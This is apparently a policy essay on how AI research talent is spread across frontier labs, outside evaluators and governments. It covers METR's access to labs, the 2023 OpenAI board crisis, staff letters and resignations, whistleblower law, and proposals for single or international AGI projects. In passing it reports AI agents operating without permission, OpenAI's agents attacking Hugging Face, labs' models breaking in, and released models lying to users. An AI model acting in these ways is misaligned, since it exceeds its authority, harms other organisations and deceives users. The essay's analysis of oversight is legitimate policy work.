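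Readers have to take much of METR's assessment of Anthropic on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the assessment harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable, and would apply even to a lab with nothing to hide. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the evidence, which is a good reason to admit more than one evaluator.

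### Whether fewer labs are easier to cover

People who worry about concentration say it leaves fewer people available to work as outside evaluators. Others reply that a small group of evaluators can cover a few labs more easily than many labs. These claims are compatible, because the share of talent outside the labs affects how many evaluators there could be, while the number of competing labs affects how many are needed.

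Suppose every lab needs four evaluators to learn its systems, plus one for each 100 researchers. Three labs of 300 researchers need 21 evaluators, and nine labs of 100 need 45. If only 100 capable people work outside the labs in either case, covering nine labs would take almost half of them. If three labs had 200 researchers each and 400 capable people worked outside, the labs would need only 18 evaluators. These staffing figures are invented, but whenever each lab needs a fixed number of evaluators to learn its systems, spreading the same researchers across more labs increases the total needed.

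Giving each of the five leading American developers a team the size of METR's at Anthropic would take 30 people. That is more than METR's technical staff, but several organisations together could probably provide that many. Covering nine labs would take 54. METR has already examined four labs in a single exercise, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside the labs could plausibly start operating without permission on a small scale, and that more robust unauthorised operations would soon become much more plausible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two months after METR published the report.

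Relying on a small group also has drawbacks. If one organisation checks every lab with the same methods, it will probably miss the same faults at all of them. It also becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) describes a sustained attack on its systems in May by hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. If an evaluator depends on three labs for its subject matter and offends one, it loses a third of what it studies.

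Nobody has measured how many evaluators the labs have hired away. But several of the problems in these cases came from limited access, which a lab can agree to expand, and more evaluators would not have solved them. If OpenAI had sent the same transcripts to 50 investigators, they still couldn't have run the main model or examined its training. More evaluators would not have shortened Anthropic's redactions either.

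Voluntary agreements do not give evaluators access to a lab that refuses. SpaceXAI took no part in METR's exercise with the other four leading American developers, and METR could not have compelled it to. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority to enter, METR depends on Anthropic's permission.

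A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter suggested that if companies won't grant this voluntarily, a law should require it after any sufficiently severe incident. Such a law would have let investigators of the Hugging Face attack choose their own questions and dates. Investigations would still need people who can interpret the findings. The EU AI Office already has legal powers, but it buys some of that expertise from METR.

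## The power of staff and the dependence on a few people

A lab can turn away outside evaluators, but it can't build models without its own researchers. This gives researchers power over their employers, and they have used it several times since 2018. Their biggest victory was over OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit.

### Why a lab fears losing its staff

The venture capitalist writing for Brookings attributes this power to supply and demand. Most technology companies can choose from thousands of people for almost any role. Frontier research often takes doctoral-level training and experience with enormous clusters of chips, so a lab can't replace people quickly. He thinks an AI lab might not survive losing its staff.

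Leaving together is a much stronger threat than leaving alone. A lab with 300 researchers can cover the work of one who resigns, but if 290 resign, it would have to refill almost every post from a very small pool of candidates. Anyone who resigns alone gives up pay and shares and probably changes nothing, so each person wants to know what the others will do. They can find out by watching colleagues add their names to a letter.

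This power has limits. Executives control the budgets, and the Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. A lab will also have less to fear from a walkout as AI does more of its research. And the scarcity of talent gives staff power, but no particular reason to use it for safety.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave few details.

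More of the reasons emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had written a document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. It ran to 52 pages, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Altman rejected these descriptions in court. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whose account of 2023 was right.

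People still disagree about whether the firing had anything to do with safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, found a breakdown in trust but no concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. But Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true. The directors may have had no particular dangerous product in mind, but a board needs accurate information from its chief executive to judge safety.

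Over the weekend, senior executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023)).

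Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made the threat believable. Gulf News reported that the letter said Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job. On Tuesday Microsoft's technology chief publicly offered to match their pay. The head of Salesforce had made researchers a similar offer the day before, according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*.

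Sutskever signed the letter too, and later testified that he had feared the company would otherwise be destroyed (CTech). The remaining directors had meanwhile discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger did not happen. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman. Of the directors who had voted to fire him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He described their input as suggestions.

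The signatures don't show that 97% of the staff thought Altman was the safer choice. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) considered that sale almost certain to fall through without him. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reports that some employees felt pressure to sign and that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. But the directors couldn't have tested the threat without risking the company. If it had been real, most of the company's talent would have moved to Microsoft, which has no nonprofit board.

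The board had the legal right to fire Altman, as WilmerHale confirmed, but it couldn't keep him out without the staff's support. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous but profitable product could face the same problem, since stopping it would lower the value of employees' shares. The case is weaker evidence about that situation because the directors acted without warning, a full inquiry or much explanation, and WilmerHale found that they hadn't expected to destabilise the company. If employees had seen evidence of a specific danger, they might have been divided over his firing.

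The new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Staff at a single national project would have lost bargaining power, because they would have had no comparable employer at home. The project's board could have removed a chief executive more easily, but employees would also have found it harder to restrain a reckless management.

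### What staff letters have achieved

The letter of 2023 is one of several in which AI workers have tried to influence their companies or governments.

| Letter | Signatories | Main demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 | Leave a Pentagon programme and promise never to build warfare technology | Google let the contract expire and ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025 |
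| OpenAI staff, 2023 | 747 | Altman's return and the board's resignation | Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board |
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | 13 | Freedom to raise concerns about AI risks without retaliation | California later protected some employees who report such risks |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,134 at launch | American help in building the tools to slow AI development if necessary | Lab chiefs endorsed pacing, but no binding limit followed |

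Google's staff came closest to changing a company's policy against its managers' wishes when they protested Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Only about 5% of the workforce signed a letter opposing the work, and about a dozen employees resigned, but Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. The contract was small for a company of Google's size, so Google gave up little revenue by dropping it. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, which shows how little staff at one company can do about work that its competitors will accept.

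Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US military over military uses of AI. They argued that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that this works only "if none of us know where the others stand". The military still ended Anthropic's contract, but staff who tell each other where their companies stand could weaken a race to the bottom, and this is easier when there are few companies.

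The "Right to Warn" signatories had much less bargaining power. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and many had already left. They said confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and to tolerate public disclosure when those channels fail.

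"Pacing the Frontier" had far more support, but it wasn't a staff revolt against company leaders. Amodei signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). That would be about 6% of the researchers and advanced engineers Zeki Data counted at ten companies, if every signatory held such a job.

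The letter asked for the means to slow down later, and its signatories accepted that no lab could realistically stop alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes that summer's training pauses partly to growing concern of this kind. The break-ins by the labs' own models probably explain the pauses better. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together to bring back their chief executive, but staff have yet to show that they would do the same to make a lab slow down.

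### Leaving in protest

Researchers who resign over safety can speak more freely, but they can no longer see what the lab is doing. The benefit to the public depends on what they reveal.

One of the most useful disclosures came in May 2024, when journalists published the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. The company had been asking them to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after they were published. The disclosure was useful because outsiders could check it and the company could fix the problem within weeks.

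Staff who resigned later mostly offered judgements. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would encourage the company to manipulate users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the same week and wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, argued in The Atlantic that labs should be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

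Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached the largest audience. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff didn't grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

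Two people who stayed at Anthropic then made some of the most informative statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. Coxon's departure prompted these remarks, but neither man had to resign to make them. Speaking this openly may be riskier at OpenAI, given the disputed dismissals there in October.

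The effect of losing an inside critic depends on who replaces them. Suppose eight people on a team of 20 would object to a risky release, and four of them resign. If none of the replacements would object, the share of objectors falls from 40% to 20%. If all four would, it stays at 40%, although the newcomers will probably have less influence at first. The Brookings essay suggests that replacements often have similar ideas to the people they replace. But a former employee's knowledge of the lab's models goes out of date within months, while an employee who stays can object to each new model.

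### What the law protects

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Existing laws mainly protect people who report crimes, fraud or breaches of particular regulations, and a lab can take a serious risk without committing any of these.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees who report AI dangers or violations to the federal government, including Congress. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage such reports. Twenty-two groups later backed the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), but by June 2026 it had not left the committee that first received it (wtfvote.us, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).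 Only one of that committee's 23 members was a cosponsor (Legisletter, *S. 1792*).

California has gone further. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Employees whose jobs don't involve safety may not be covered, and the law does not give employees a general right to take confidential information to the press. The European Union scheduled protection for people who report breaches of its AI Act to begin in August 2026.

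### When safety work depends on one leader

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over much of the alignment work, left for Anthropic in August, the third leader of that work to leave in about three months.

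Campbell worked on a separate team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of very capable AI. OpenAI dissolved the team late in 2024, around the time its senior adviser left. The company offered members other jobs, but Campbell didn't think she could do the work she wanted in any of them, so she left too. When a leader leaves, a lab can therefore also lose people who had no plans to leave.

The departures may have been a symptom of the company's declining interest in safety as well as a cause of the team's end. Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Campbell also described a shift from research towards commercial products. If the company had already lost interest, keeping Leike might not have saved the team.

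Some of the research continued. OpenAI moved people to other teams, and Leike resumed similar work at Anthropic. The industry therefore kept some of the expertise that OpenAI lost, but Leike's move helped Anthropic's models more than OpenAI's, and it was possible only because another frontier lab existed.

### What changes when there are few labs

Suppose each lab's safety work depends on one leader, and each leader has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. On average, a fifth of the labs lose their leader each year, whether there are three labs or nine. But the chance that at least two-thirds of them lose their leader in the same year is about 10% with three labs and 0.3% with nine. With fewer labs, departures are therefore more likely to disrupt most of the frontier's safety work at once.

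Larger labs can protect themselves against losing a safety leader by training deputies. If a leader and a deputy each have a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of losing both is only 4%. OpenAI's experience suggests that safety leaders often leave for related reasons, in which case a deputy helps much less.

Having few labs also limits where a dissenter can go. If a researcher has a 20% chance of finding any given rival acceptable, she has a 36% chance of finding at least one acceptable lab among two rivals and an 83% chance among eight. Her real chances are probably worse, because labs under the same pressures tend to have the same faults. Coxon had already tried two of the leading labs and thought both irresponsible.

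A researcher who leaves a lab could work for an outside evaluator, but there are few such jobs, or for a university, where she would lose access to unreleased models. She could also found a lab, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI and as Sutskever did with Safe Superintelligence. A researcher who leaves because labs are racing can therefore end up adding another competitor.

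## Policies that would move AI researchers

Most AI researchers chose their own employers, so nobody planned how many frontier labs there would be or how many capable people would work outside them. Several proposals would change those numbers. Some would gather researchers into fewer organisations, others would help governments and universities employ more of them, and the most drastic would stop some of their research.

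### One project for the West

In a 2024 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would happen to racing, security and the concentration of power if the US government merged all of the country's AGI projects or shut down all but the leader.

A single project would end racing between American companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it looks, because regulators could also slow several separate labs. Competition can even improve safety, if companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. In practice, other labs copied Anthropic's safety framework, but labs also copied each other in weakening their promises to pause.

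Merging American AI labs could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling every American lab's chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at a critical moment. But China might merge its own labs in response. If the United States was 12 months ahead and a merger gained it six months, a Chinese response that gained eight would leave the lead at ten. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his co-authors argue that rivals would take hostile countermeasures instead of accepting permanent inferiority, in a passage relayed by Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025).

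Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, so they don't think security settles whether to have one. They worry most about the concentration of power. Companies with competitors have to sell their best models to keep their customers, while a single project could keep its best models to itself. The project would also work closely with the government, so the government, one of the few institutions able to restrain it, would no longer be a check on it.

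The share of researchers working outside a project also matters because a developer could secretly train a model to favour its leaders' interests, and finding such a hidden loyalty takes rare skill. With several labs, a rival's staff would have both the skill and a motive to look for it, whereas a single project might employ almost everyone who could find it.

The designers of a single project could include safeguards, such as limits on political lobbying or a duty to let other companies sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these would last, because a very powerful project could ignore them without losing customers. They tentatively conclude that a single project would do more harm than good, but stress that nobody should be confident either way.

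Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept much more concentrated power in exchange for even a modest reduction in that risk. They also say they could be wrong about whether regulation can restrain separate labs. The voluntary and mostly separate measures of 2026 give little reason for optimism that it can.

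### What readers of the note replied

The main objection in the comments on Forethought's note was that every additional project is another chance of disaster. One author replied that one good lab might make the others safer. It could share a method for aligning powerful models, or prove by experiment that ordinary training makes models scheme against their developers. The critic thought a shared method would have a 75% chance of meaningfully reducing the risk, but gave the experimental evidence only a 30% chance. He also doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets.

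The author preferred a hypothetical world with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, to one with a single project that has a 40% chance of having solved it. The single project would have a 60% chance of leaving the world with no aligned system. Five projects would guarantee two aligned systems, but also three misaligned ones. The better choice depends on whether the two aligned systems could contain the three misaligned ones, so the disagreement is largely about whether attack is easier than defence.

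Some months later the critic added that companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and that customers, himself included, had kept using them because they were so capable. The author agreed that this was modest evidence against relying on consumers, and said that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. In Polborn's model, by contrast, two rivals are the most dangerous number, so the case for a small number above one is far from secure.

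Other readers thought the note had undervalued delay. One argued that a central project would slow AI development massively, as he believed had happened with fusion power, where decades of government funding for one reactor design had crowded out better ideas. Another replied that fusion had lacked suitable materials and electronics, and would have been held back however many projects there were. If a single project would be slow, people who want more time for safety research should count that in its favour. Hadshar and Davidson had treated it mainly as a threat to the American lead.

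According to another comment, a central project could stop to investigate a warning sign, such as a model that appeared to be scheming. A regulator overseeing several labs could order the same investigation, but the commenter expected most of the technical talent to stay with the labs. This is a good argument for a single project only if regulators can't recruit that talent. If better pay would attract it, a government could get much of the benefit without merging the labs.

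A single employer could also pay researchers less, because they would have no competing offers at home. Some might then move to universities or evaluators, where the pay would no longer be so much worse. A merger could slightly increase the share of researchers working outside the project, unless its secrecy rules stopped people from leaving with what they knew.

In the most interesting design in the thread, one closely monitored project would do all pretraining and test the results for catastrophic risks, and more than five companies would then adapt its models and sell them. No company could race to train a larger model, but thousands of people outside the project would know its models well. Those companies would not be frontier labs by the usual definition, so the plan would cut the number of such labs to one while raising the share of researchers outside frontier labs. The plan's weakness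 is that every company would depend on the project's models and might hesitate to criticise the project.

No American government has created such a project, and the White House Accord leaves its signatories as separate companies. Some people, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, want the state to take them over. But public ownership doesn't determine the number of labs. The government owned both Los Alamos and Livermore and had them compete.

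### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more favourable to a merger, provided that several democracies control it. The model is Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it could get far enough ahead to slow down later.

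The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. Each founder's leader would have switches to shut down the project's data centres, and nobody could decrypt the models without the consent of at least six founders.

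The draft treaty attached to the plan contains a possible loophole because it omits the requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree on major decisions. Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but would have no votes. If they bought the full 23% on offer and those shares didn't count towards the total number of votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone.

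Including other countries in a government AI project could help it recruit researchers. Some American researchers might refuse to work for a purely American government project, or to accept its security rules, and foreign researchers might not want to help one country dominate the rest. Forethought also suggests that allies could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. Such a ban would quickly affect labs that recruit worldwide, but it would punish individuals for their nationality, and many might stay in California anyway.

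A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues that if AGI quickly produced far more capable successors, the organisation that built it might be able to disarm every rival and become a world government in practice. The note therefore prefers a coalition of democracies to a company or a single state. It also favours temporary rules that members would have to renegotiate, since nobody yet knows how to design such a government. The argument is much weaker if AI improves gradually enough for competitors to keep up.

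The international plan's supporters admit that it could be slow and badly run, and that involving more countries would make secrets harder to keep. It might not include China, in which case the most dangerous race would continue. It only partly addresses Hadshar and Davidson's worry about power, because the largest member keeps a majority. The project remains a sketch, and its author doesn't currently plan to develop it further.

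### What a "CERN for AI" would do

People often call proposals like this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN has a few thousand staff, and the much larger number of scientists who use its machines mostly keep their jobs at universities. The comparison is therefore misleading if it suggests that CERN employs most of Europe's particle physicists. An AI laboratory that copied CERN would share equipment with outside researchers instead of employing them all.

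The closest thing to one began on 2 December 2026, when Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private research venture called the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland back it. They plan a nonprofit laboratory that will recruit researchers and choose its own projects, such as models that predict how physical scenes change. The first phase is meant to pool more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have promised €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

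The seven countries are also considering setting aside 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, equal to about 11,400 processors running all year. That would be a lot of computing power for university scientists, but a promise of €1 billion, much of it spread over five years, is small compared with the billions of dollars it costs to train one frontier model.

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027. With this budget, it is unlikely to become a contender soon. It could still increase the share of researchers outside the leading labs if it hires from those labs or keeps people in Europe who would otherwise have joined one. If it hires mainly from European universities, it will only move people who are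 already outside. How much other researchers gain will depend on the terms on which the founders publish models and results, which they have not yet announced.

### Mergers and OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Labs could also combine without a government plan. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a second project has a reason to enter if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. By the same reasoning, the number of labs that can survive is roughly the industry's revenue divided by what it costs one lab to keep up. If revenue was $300 billion a year and keeping up cost $60 billion, five labs could break even. If that cost doubled while revenue stayed the same, only two could.

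A company can absorb a competitor by hiring its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited most of Inflection AI's staff, including two of its three founders, and paid to license its models. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. British competition officials decided that the hiring amounted to a merger but allowed it. The number of frontier developers fell, but the share of researchers working outside AI developers stayed about the same, because almost everyone went from one developer to another.

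A merger forced by costs removes the lab that runs out of money first, which may not be the least careful. It also leaves dissenters with fewer employers to move to. The five leading American developers were still separate companies in December 2026, and antitrust law would make a merger between any two of them difficult.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI kept the promise, one fewer lab would be competing when racing is most dangerous.

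The clause would be hard to apply because OpenAI would have to decide that it was losing, that the winner shared its values and that success was near. If two rivals each believe they have a 60% chance of getting there first, both can keep competing. Investors who paid for a share of a winner might also object. Adding OpenAI's researchers to the leading project could speed it up unless both sides had agreed to spend the extra effort on safety. No rival has made a similar promise that is as well known. OpenAI hasn't announced that it has applied the clause, and it was still competing with Anthropic and other labs at the end of 2026.

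### Paying people to work outside the labs

A government that hires researchers from the labs, or researchers who would otherwise have joined them, increases the share of researchers working outside the labs without creating a new competitor. Hiring a professor or a METR researcher doesn't increase that share, because they already work outside the labs.

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading researcher can earn at a lab. Congress already lets some financial regulators pay more than other agencies, and it could do the same for AI testers. Paying a hundred testers $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year in salaries, less than the yearly average of the offer Meta reportedly made to one researcher. Labs could outbid the government for any particular person, but probably not for everyone who would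 prefer public work at a decent salary.

Britain provides the best evidence that this can succeed. Its AI Security Institute adds an allowance to civil-service salaries and has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. It has more than 100 technical staff, about four times as many as METR. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute probably hired many of its other staff from universities, so its effect on the outside share is smaller than its size suggests.

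Such gains can easily disappear, as they did in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI began a hiring drive, and more than 250 AI specialists had joined the government through various technology programmes by October 2024, according to a White House fact sheet. Many probably helped agencies use AI and were not qualified to examine a frontier model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration soon dismissed many recently hired staff across the government.

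In December 2025 the same administration announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. Such a fellowship increases the share of talent outside the labs only while people are serving. If 100 people who would otherwise work at labs join each year for two-year terms, there are at most 200 extra outsiders at any time, however long the programme runs. Former fellows who join labs bring some understanding of government with them, but a fellow who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it.

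Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, avoid part of the pay problem. A 1970 American law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, which can keep paying them. It doesn't cover private companies, so it mostly moves people who are already outside the labs. Borrowing from the labs would bring in more up-to-date knowledge but also create a conflict of interest. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) used one possible safeguard. Its industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto, and the other contributors didn't have to act on their comments.

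### Visas and public computing

Visas can increase the number of capable people in a country, but their effect on the share outside the labs depends on where the newcomers work. Suppose a country has 1,000 such people, 100 of them outside the labs, and admits another 100. If 90 of the newcomers join labs, the outside share stays at 10%. If all of them have to work for universities or evaluators, it rises to 18%.

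US universities and nonprofit research organisations already have one advantage over the leading AI labs in hiring from abroad, because they are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas for skilled workers. But in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new applications, and a lab that pays researchers millions can afford that far more easily than a university department can. Visas also do little to help the government hire AI testers, since most federal jobs are open only to citizens. And a country that attracts researchers may take them from another country's universities, so the share of the world's researchers working outside the leading labs may stay the same or fall.

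Public computing programmes try to make jobs outside the labs more attractive, or at least more useful. The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers access to chips, data and models from government agencies and companies. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, and by the middle of 2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams. That count doesn't show how many researchers stayed at universities because of the pilot, or how many studied safety.

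The labs sometimes supply such computing. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), several developers have pledged $2.4 billion worth to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. Donated computing is welcome, but labs may withdraw it from researchers who criticise them. A very large public programme could create a new competitor to the labs if its users pooled their allocations to train a frontier model, but this is unlikely at present budgets.

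### Stopping some of the research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, believes that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4. Forethought's international project would require permission only above 10²⁷. Under MIRI's treaty, people could keep using existing AI systems, but member countries would move large groups of AI chips to monitored sites.

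The draft also restricts research, because limits on computing weaken as methods improve. If better methods kept halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the same number of operations would be 64 times as effective after four years. Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide, such as more efficient training methods and ways to train a model on scattered computers. Work on ordinary applications would continue.

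AI research is harder to monitor than chips. To restrict it, the draft relies on legal bans and checks, including interviews with researchers, auditors placed in some organisations and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would have to be AI talent themselves to recognise forbidden work. If each could monitor 50 people, covering the 20,900 people in Zeki Data's count would take more than 400 inspectors. Closing the frontier labs would make inspectors much easier to recruit.

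The threat to liberty is a serious objection. A researcher could break the law by working out an idea on her own computer or explaining it to a colleague, and a government with a list of people to watch might use it for other purposes. American law has a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. But far more people want to improve software than to design bombs, and it would be much harder to draw the line between a useful program and a forbidden one.

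Enforcement of a ban might fail even if people accepted the principle. Small experiments need little equipment, a government could hide a secret team, and a list of human researchers would not cover work done by AI agents. Monitoring chips would detect some of the agents' work, which runs on them. If only some countries joined, researchers could move to the others, so a badly enforced ban might shift frontier research to places with weaker oversight. Supporters can answer that the ban would still delay frontier research, because few countries have the chips and expertise to take over quickly.

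Some American politicians now want something close to this. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari asking Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Townhall cites a September poll in which most respondents favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. But no government has adopted MIRI's draft, and President Trump has rejected even a slowdown.

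Townhall proposes a milder limit, under which each developer would devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving users. It cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40% for this. Raising the share from 40% to 75% would cut what is left for research and training from 60% to 25%, without restricting what anyone may study. Meta has pledged to devote most of its computing to users, and Townhall suggests that evaluators already inside the labs could check the figures. But a lab that doubled its total computing power would recover much of the loss, and researchers with too few chips might move to a company that hadn't agreed to the limit.

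### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Number of contenders | Outside share | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Western project | Falls to one in the West; Chinese labs remain | Probably falls if the project hires reviewers or stops staff from leaving | Not adopted |
| One project for pretraining, with other companies adapting its models | Falls to one in the West | Rises, since those companies no longer train frontier models | Suggested in online comments |
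| Intelsat for AGI | Falls to one project among members | Depends on who employs researchers from the companies it doesn't hire | Draft only |
| European Future AI Initiative | Unchanged unless it reaches the frontier | Rises if it hires people from labs or bound for them | Launched; laboratory due in 2027 |
| Mergers between labs | Falls | Roughly unchanged | Five leading US developers still separate |
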